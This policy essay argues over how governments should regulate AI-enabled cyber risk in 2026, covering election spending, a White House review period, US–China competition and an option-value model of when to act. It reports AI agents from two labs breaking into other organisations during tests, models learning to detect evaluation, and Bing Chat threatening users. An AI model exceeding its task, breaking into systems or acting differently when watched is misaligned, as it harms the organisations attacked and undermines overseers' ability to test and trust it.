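The veto delayed regulation in California but didn't end it. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law, also by Senator Wiener, that relies mainly on transparency and incident reporting. A year later he signed the two bills on outside assessors and auditors, and in November voters elected Wiener to Congress. SB 1047 probably wouldn't have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which did far less than $500 million in damage, but a compulsory safety plan might have made developers think earlier about containing agents during tests.

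### Investors and election money

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimated that about 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Many people who have never thought about AI policy could therefore lose savings if growth slowed sharply. A serious AI-enabled attack could also cost them money, but investors can more easily estimate the losses from a delayed product.

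Some investors and developers also spent heavily on the midterm elections through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The table compares the two largest networks of AI super PACs, with totals from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
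| Main backers | OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and other investors | Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winning candidates | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, compared with Public First's 59%, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from election filings that by late October only 5% of the industry groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him this was because the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future's explanation, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, was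 that money was more effective in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and influence their views on AI.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much, $15 million, supporting him. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. Bores said the spending had helped make AI a political issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

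Other spending achieved even less. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI regulation.

These cases suggest that the groups couldn't reliably buy either a seat or a legislator's vote. The money may still have had an effect, because a politician may avoid the subject after seeing $8 million spent on someone else's race. Outsiders can't easily measure that fear, and they can't always see where the money comes from or goes. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) points out that Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Anthropic has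 likewise given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections.

### The White House and the race with China

Trump resists a slowdown mainly because the United States could lose its lead over China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Amodei shares part of this concern and wants any slowdown to come with tighter limits on chip exports and better protection against model theft.

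The argument assumes that Chinese companies would continue at the same speed if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

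Slowing development itself would use up some of the United States' lead over China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can accept this loss because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Both arguments rest on rough estimates, and Chinese spies might steal a model that an American company was holding back. Parrack's argument also depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips.

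The administration hasn't consistently protected that advantage. In December 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. The administration would presumably have refused if it had put the lead over China above everything else, so commercial interests probably mattered too.

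Fear of China is also a much stronger argument against a pause than against most of the security measures under discussion. A developer can keep training its next model while officials test the finished one. Reporting a break-in or repairing a hospital's computers doesn't slow American AI research either.

Many people around Trump also distrust licensing. They think a government that can approve models will favour established companies, and that voluntary schemes tend to become compulsory. Lutnick's use of export controls against Anthropic gives some support to the worry about arbitrary power, although Trump's own administration used them.

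### From 90 days to 30

The June executive order shows how people with access to the president can affect the details of a policy. Between the May draft and the signed order, the maximum length of the government's review fell from 90 days to 30. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, wrote in a June note to clients that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Measured by the maximum number of days, they obtained

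(90 − 30) ÷ (90 − 14) ≈ 79%

of the reduction they wanted.

BGR also repeated reports that Trump had rejected the draft after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period "a minor win" for the technology industry and allies such as Sacks. In his view, they failed to stop the rest of the order, including the government's power to decide which models the framework covers. Another change between the drafts gave the commerce secretary a formal role in the consultations.

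The period became shorter, and some in the industry had asked for this. Sacks also reportedly spoke up before Trump cancelled the signing. Their objections probably caused the cut, but this isn't proven, because the White House hasn't explained why it chose 30 days. Officials could have concluded on their own that 30 days was long enough for a test. BGR is also an imperfect source, since lobbying firms benefit when clients believe lobbying works.

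The cut to the government's review period may have done less harm to security than it seems, because banks, hospitals and software companies get early access only after that period ends. A 90-day review could have left them waiting three months to use the model for repairs. The cut does more harm to difficult tests, such as checking whether a model will go beyond its task over several weeks of work. A better compromise would have been to share the model with defenders after 30 days and let the testers continue.

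### Agencies, infrastructure operators and allies

Security agencies have reasons to support early testing. They are likely to take some of the blame for a successful attack, and new duties, such as the NSA's role in the June order, bring them staff and influence. But there is little public evidence of what they asked for in private, and their published statements mostly advise others to improve their defences.

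Operators of hospitals, banks and water systems benefit from measures that give them tools without imposing duties, as parts of the June order do. Stricter patching deadlines would protect the public better but cost the operators money, so they may well favor rules for AI developers over rules for themselves.

Allied governments depend on models they don't control. In September, for example, the White House asked American developers to withhold models from Britain's AISI. Allies want early access and can offer skilled testers in return. Kumari warns that they could lose influence over AI rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a contest between themselves. An American law entitling allied testers to access would be more dependable than an official's goodwill, but allies have no vote in Congress, and its members have little electoral reason to pass one.

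### Congress, the states and the committees

The hardest dispute in Congress is whether a federal law should override state AI laws. Developers who sell in every state would prefer one set of rules to fifty, and small companies may find it especially hard to comply with so many. Supporters of state laws fear that Congress will replace those laws with something weaker. The groups that spent money on the midterms also disagree about this.

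Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws lost a major vote in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. OpenAI used to want Congress alone to make the rules, much as the administration did. OpenAI's Lehane now supports what he calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws and Congress later turns them into a national standard. He says this shouldn't freeze the requirements, but the wording of a federal law will determine whether it sets a minimum or a maximum.

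A compromise can also lose support on every side. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Committees also defend their own powers. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, hadn't ruled out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues write, citing Semafor, that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the panel to protect their jurisdictions. The bills listed in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) would give the lead role to different parts of the government. Mark Warner's bill would have NIST lead the testing of models, Obernolte's would let the commerce secretary suspend them, and Ted Lieu's would let the homeland security secretary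 order shutdowns. The choice of agency would also affect which committees oversee the work.

A group that wants no law can succeed even after losing many elections, because it needs to block a bill at only one stage. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take 67 senators and 290 House members. Democrats will have 259 House seats, so even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives would have to join them.

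### What the voters were angry about

Voters strongly encouraged Congress to act on AI. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of midterm voters called data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" one, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Regulation already had wide support in 2025, when 80% of American adults told Gallup they wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

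The exit poll doesn't show how much cyber risk mattered. In other accounts, the same 56% covers "AI and data centers" together, so it could include people worried about jobs, electricity bills, hacking or all three. Voters also cared more about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

Most of the other evidence concerns opposition to data centres, which are easier to campaign against than software flaws because they are large buildings near people's homes. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites one count in which voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard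 line on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost even though he had promised to stop issuing permits for them.

The break-ins may still have added to the general distrust. NDTV Profit cites both AI-enabled hacks and data centres as reasons for growing concern over the year. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres mostly reflects wider economic worries about AI. If he is right, legislators could satisfy many voters by protecting jobs and limiting electricity prices, without doing anything about cyber security.

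Supporters of early action on cyber risk gained some allies. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote a major AI law in Colorado, will enter the House with experience of drafting such laws. They can use the public's distrust of AI to win votes for testing and incident reporting, but they will have to explain how these measures relate to that distrust, because a ban on new data centres would not protect a hospital from an AI agent running in an existing one.

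## When is it better to wait for more evidence?

A government that acts on a warning has to choose a measure when it knows least about the danger. It may restrict the wrong models or hinder people who repair software, and a mistaken measure may remain in place after the danger has passed. If the government waits a few months, it might learn which measure it needs, or that it needs none.

### How early rules go wrong

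Many AI laws and bills apply only to models trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers now also improve models by letting them use more computing power while they work on an answer, so a model trained just below the threshold may be as capable as one above it. Legislators who set a threshold before this technique became common could easily have missed this problem.

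Patience has paid off before, as when the US standards agency avoided adopting SIKE, the encryption method that researchers later broke.

A mistaken rule can also be hard to remove. It creates work for auditors, compliance departments and perhaps a new agency, all of which then have a reason to defend it. Large developers that have already paid to comply may want to keep the rule too, since it burdens their smaller competitors more.

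Early restrictions can also slow defenders. In April, Schneier (2026) argued in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* that AI gave defenders an advantage for the time being. A defender only has to find a flaw to fix it, while an attacker also has to turn it into a working attack, which is harder for a model. He expected the advantage to shrink as stronger models became public. If he is right, keeping a model from defenders does the most damage early on, when they could gain most from it. A selective release avoids much of this damage. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in credits to use it.

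### Security specialists who doubt the alarm

In June, the Five Eyes agencies warned that organisations had months to prepare. Steven Swift of the security firm Suzu Labs called the statement "fear-mongering", according to ClearanceJobs. He accepts that AI agents can carry out attacks, but says these are the same attacks people already run with ordinary software, and that they succeed because organisations have underinvested in security for years.

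Others had said similar things about Mythos Preview in April. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, called the model "legitimately impressive" at finding bugs, but complained that much of the industry was forgetting how attackers get into organisations. Hamiel (2026), in *A Reasoned Take On Mythos For Security Leaders*, dismissed much of the talk of a "vulnerability apocalypse" as speculation and hype, but also warned against complacency. All three men work for security firms, which usually benefit when customers are frightened, so their doubts are more credible than those of a company facing regulation.

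Evidence from curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, gives the sceptics some support. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported that Mythos had found only one flaw in it. In another AI bug-finding effort, 41 of 45 findings were real problems, but Stenberg considered them trivial and thought about withdrawing. Curl's developers have checked their code carefully for many years, so the low count may reflect how well curl had been checked more than the model's ability. The model found far more flaws in Firefox. Minor flaws also take time to deal with. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) described the reports his project had received since about March as "high quality chaos".

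The publicity for Mythos Preview may also have overstated how much it improved on earlier models. Schneier called the announcement a "PR play" and noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced the model's discoveries with older, cheaper public models. A reader replied that, as he understood it, Aisle had told those models where to look, and that they often reported flaws in code that had none. If so, anyone using the cheaper models would waste a lot of time checking false reports.

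Other specialists think the warnings were too mild. John Strand, who spent 15 years in the Five Eyes intelligence community, told ClearanceJobs that "we are horribly behind" in understanding how quickly AI can carry out an attack. In August, Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) reported that the security firm CrowdStrike had seen an 89% rise in attacks that used AI. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and the 89% figure is hard to interpret without the number of attacks it started from. The summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations, are stronger evidence. Swift, Elze and Hamiel all gave their views before the two companies disclosed them. The agents may well have used familiar techniques, as Swift would expect, but no criminal had directed them.

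Even if the sceptics are right, their argument isn't a reason to delay improving defences. Swift, like the Five Eyes agencies, wants organisations to patch all their systems promptly, and he would welcome it if fear of AI persuaded them to. His argument does weaken the case for restricting models, since taking a model off the market achieves little if attackers can do the same damage with ordinary tools.

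### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, many people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Open-weight models are an extreme case, because a government loses most of its control on the day the developer publishes the weights. But people also come to depend on rules, which makes early mistakes in regulation hard to fix, so the dilemma doesn't always favour acting early.

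Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI models improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and a major law typically takes years. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge was concerned with how control becomes harder over time, and the evidence dilemma also includes the harm that happens while officials decide.

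The report by Bengio and colleagues had more than 100 contributing experts and doesn't recommend a policy. Its timing illustrates a problem with waiting for more evidence, which is that AI keeps developing while experts review it. The report came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. It concluded that nobody yet knew whether AI would help cyberattackers or defenders more, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after it came out.

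Evidence doesn't always improve with time. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. An official who delays a decision to wait for better tests may get results that are harder to trust.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but says that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't viable when the harm could be severe. It therefore addresses some risks now and defers others until more is known about the capabilities that would cause them. Deferring risks works only if safety research advances quickly enough for people to foresee them in time. That is far from certain for AI-enabled cyber risk, since models went from all failing AISI's hardest test to all passing it within one generation.

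### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Option value is the benefit of postponing a decision until you know more. It is high when new information could change the decision and acting now would be hard to undo, but low when the information is likely to arrive too late.

An invented example shows how to weigh these considerations. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI-enabled attacks will do severe harm, at a cost of 100 (in billions of dollars, say). The government can take a measure that costs 3 and averts 60% of the harm. If it acts now, it pays 3 for certain and still faces a 10% chance of losing the other 40, so the expected cost is

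3 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.

Never acting would cost 0.1 × 100 = 10, so acting now is better than that. But the government could also wait and take the measure only if it receives a warning. Let q be the chance that, if harm is coming, a usable warning arrives in time. If no harm is coming, there is a 20% chance of a false alarm, and the government then spends 3 for nothing. The expected cost of waiting is

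0.1 × [q(3 + 40) + (1 − q)100] + 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 10.54 − 5.7q.

Waiting costs less than acting now if q is above about 0.62. If q is 0.9, waiting costs about 5.4, which is 1.6 less than acting now. If q is 0.3, waiting costs about 8.8, which is about 1.8 more than acting now.

The result depends heavily on what the measure costs. If it costs 1 instead of 3, waiting is better only if q is above 0.88. If it costs 6, waiting is better whenever q is above 0.2.

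Being able to undo a measure strengthens the case for acting early. Suppose the measure costs 3 again, but the government can cancel it and recover 2 once it learns that no harm is coming. Acting now then costs

0.1 × 43 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.2.

Even if the government gets the same refund after a false alarm, waiting is now better only if q is above about 0.87.

Slow measures have a lower q because they need an earlier warning. Waiting is therefore most dangerous for them, though they are often the expensive measures that governments most want to postpone.

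The model leaves out a lot, and nobody knows whether 10% is the right figure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence aren't meaningful, because there are no past data to check them against. Their objection is weaker for cyberattacks, which happen constantly, but it still applies to a kind of attack that nobody has seen.

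The model also assumes that the measure works equally well whether the government takes it early or late. In practice, officials who wait might design a better one, or they might find that attackers are already inside the networks they wanted to protect. The model adds up costs regardless of who bears them, and it makes no extra allowance for a disaster a country couldn't recover from. It also treats q as fixed, although a government can raise it by paying for tests and requiring companies to report what goes wrong.

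### Does waiting produce evidence?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that governments should hold evidence of risk to a high standard before adopting "highly committal" AI policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can stop governments from ever getting the evidence they are waiting for.

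Dangers can go unreported because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use an engineer's email against them in court. A run of successes can also hide a serious danger. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

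Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. They ask readers to tell apart a 1965 statement to Congress about tobacco and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, the vetoed California AI bill. The two are strikingly similar, but that doesn't show that the letter was wrong. Someone could have correctly argued in much the same words for more evidence before checking every microwave oven for the year 2000 fault.

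Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for instance by forbidding the release of certain models. Process regulation covers how developers go about their work, and might require them to register a model, document its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and Britain had fully adopted one, by setting up its AI Security Institute.

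California's experience fits this distinction. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science." But a year later he signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules.

In July 2025, Bommasani and a slightly larger group published a fuller account of their views, which are much closer to those of Casper and colleagues than the earlier dispute would lead one to expect. They warn that industries have used uncertainty to block regulation, and say governments shouldn't sit idle while evidence is missing. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who test a model's safeguards in good faith. They also recommend making software more secure now, because its defences were inadequate even before AI. Casper and colleagues had criticised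 the 2024 essay for leaving out some of its authors' ties to AI companies, and the 2025 account discloses several.

Bommasani's group puts more weight than Casper and colleagues do on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. By that standard, the June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 were hard to justify if Anthropic is right that much weaker models could reproduce the same exploit. The group also warns against relying entirely on training compute or cost to decide which developers a rule covers. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, arguing that at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. They call this risk "practically negligible", which seems too confident now that the June export controls have given developers a reason to fear reporting problems.

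On the main question, though, the events of 2026 support Casper and colleagues. Officials gained no evidence about the break-ins by Anthropic's models during months of waiting, because no rule required anyone to search the test records.

### Which measures should wait?

How strong a warning needs to be depends on what the measure costs and how easily a government can undo it.

| Kind of measure | Examples | What to do after a credible warning |
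|---|---|---|
| Cheap and reversible | Tests before release, incident reports, taking unneeded machines off the internet, a short head start for defenders | Act at once, or before any warning |
| Costly and reversible | Restricting a finished model, pausing a training run | Act if the danger is specific and may arrive before better evidence, and set an end date |
| Costly and hard to reverse | A permanent licensing system, a ban on open-weight models, replacing a national records system | Usually wait, but prepare |

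Measures that take little money or effort and can be reversed are worth taking even on a fairly weak warning, and those that improve ordinary security are useful whatever happens with AI. The work they create can still add up. For example, each bug report sent to curl's developers took little effort to write, but together the reports created more work than the developers could easily finish. Governments should check every year which tests and reports have produced useful information, and drop the rest.

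Governments should wait for a more specific warning before taking costly but reversible measures, such as a confirmed test result or a jailbreak whose limits nobody yet knows. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models met this standard for the first few days, but probably not for all 18 days. Officials should say at the start what they need to find out and by when, and lift the restriction once they have the answer or reach the deadline. Even a reversible measure may do permanent damage, since a small company might not survive a month without its main product.

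Governments should usually delay measures that are both costly and hard to reverse, but they can prepare in the meantime. They can draft a licensing law, test it with a few willing developers, and state what evidence would lead them to adopt it. Mengesha and colleagues call this approach "monitor-and-adapt" and give Dutch flood protection as an example. Planners agree in advance which conditions will prompt them to revisit their decisions. A government could replace old computer systems in the same way, starting with the machines that attackers can reach from the internet and deciding about the others later. It could then act before it is certain, without committing the whole budget because of one warning.

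A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, so the argument for waiting applies to the developer. If a model has broken into a realistic test network, holding back its weights for 30 days gives defenders time to use the model and testers time to learn more about it, and the developer can still publish the weights afterwards. A permanent ban would give up the benefits of open models based on the same early evidence. The delay would apply only to developers the government can regulate.
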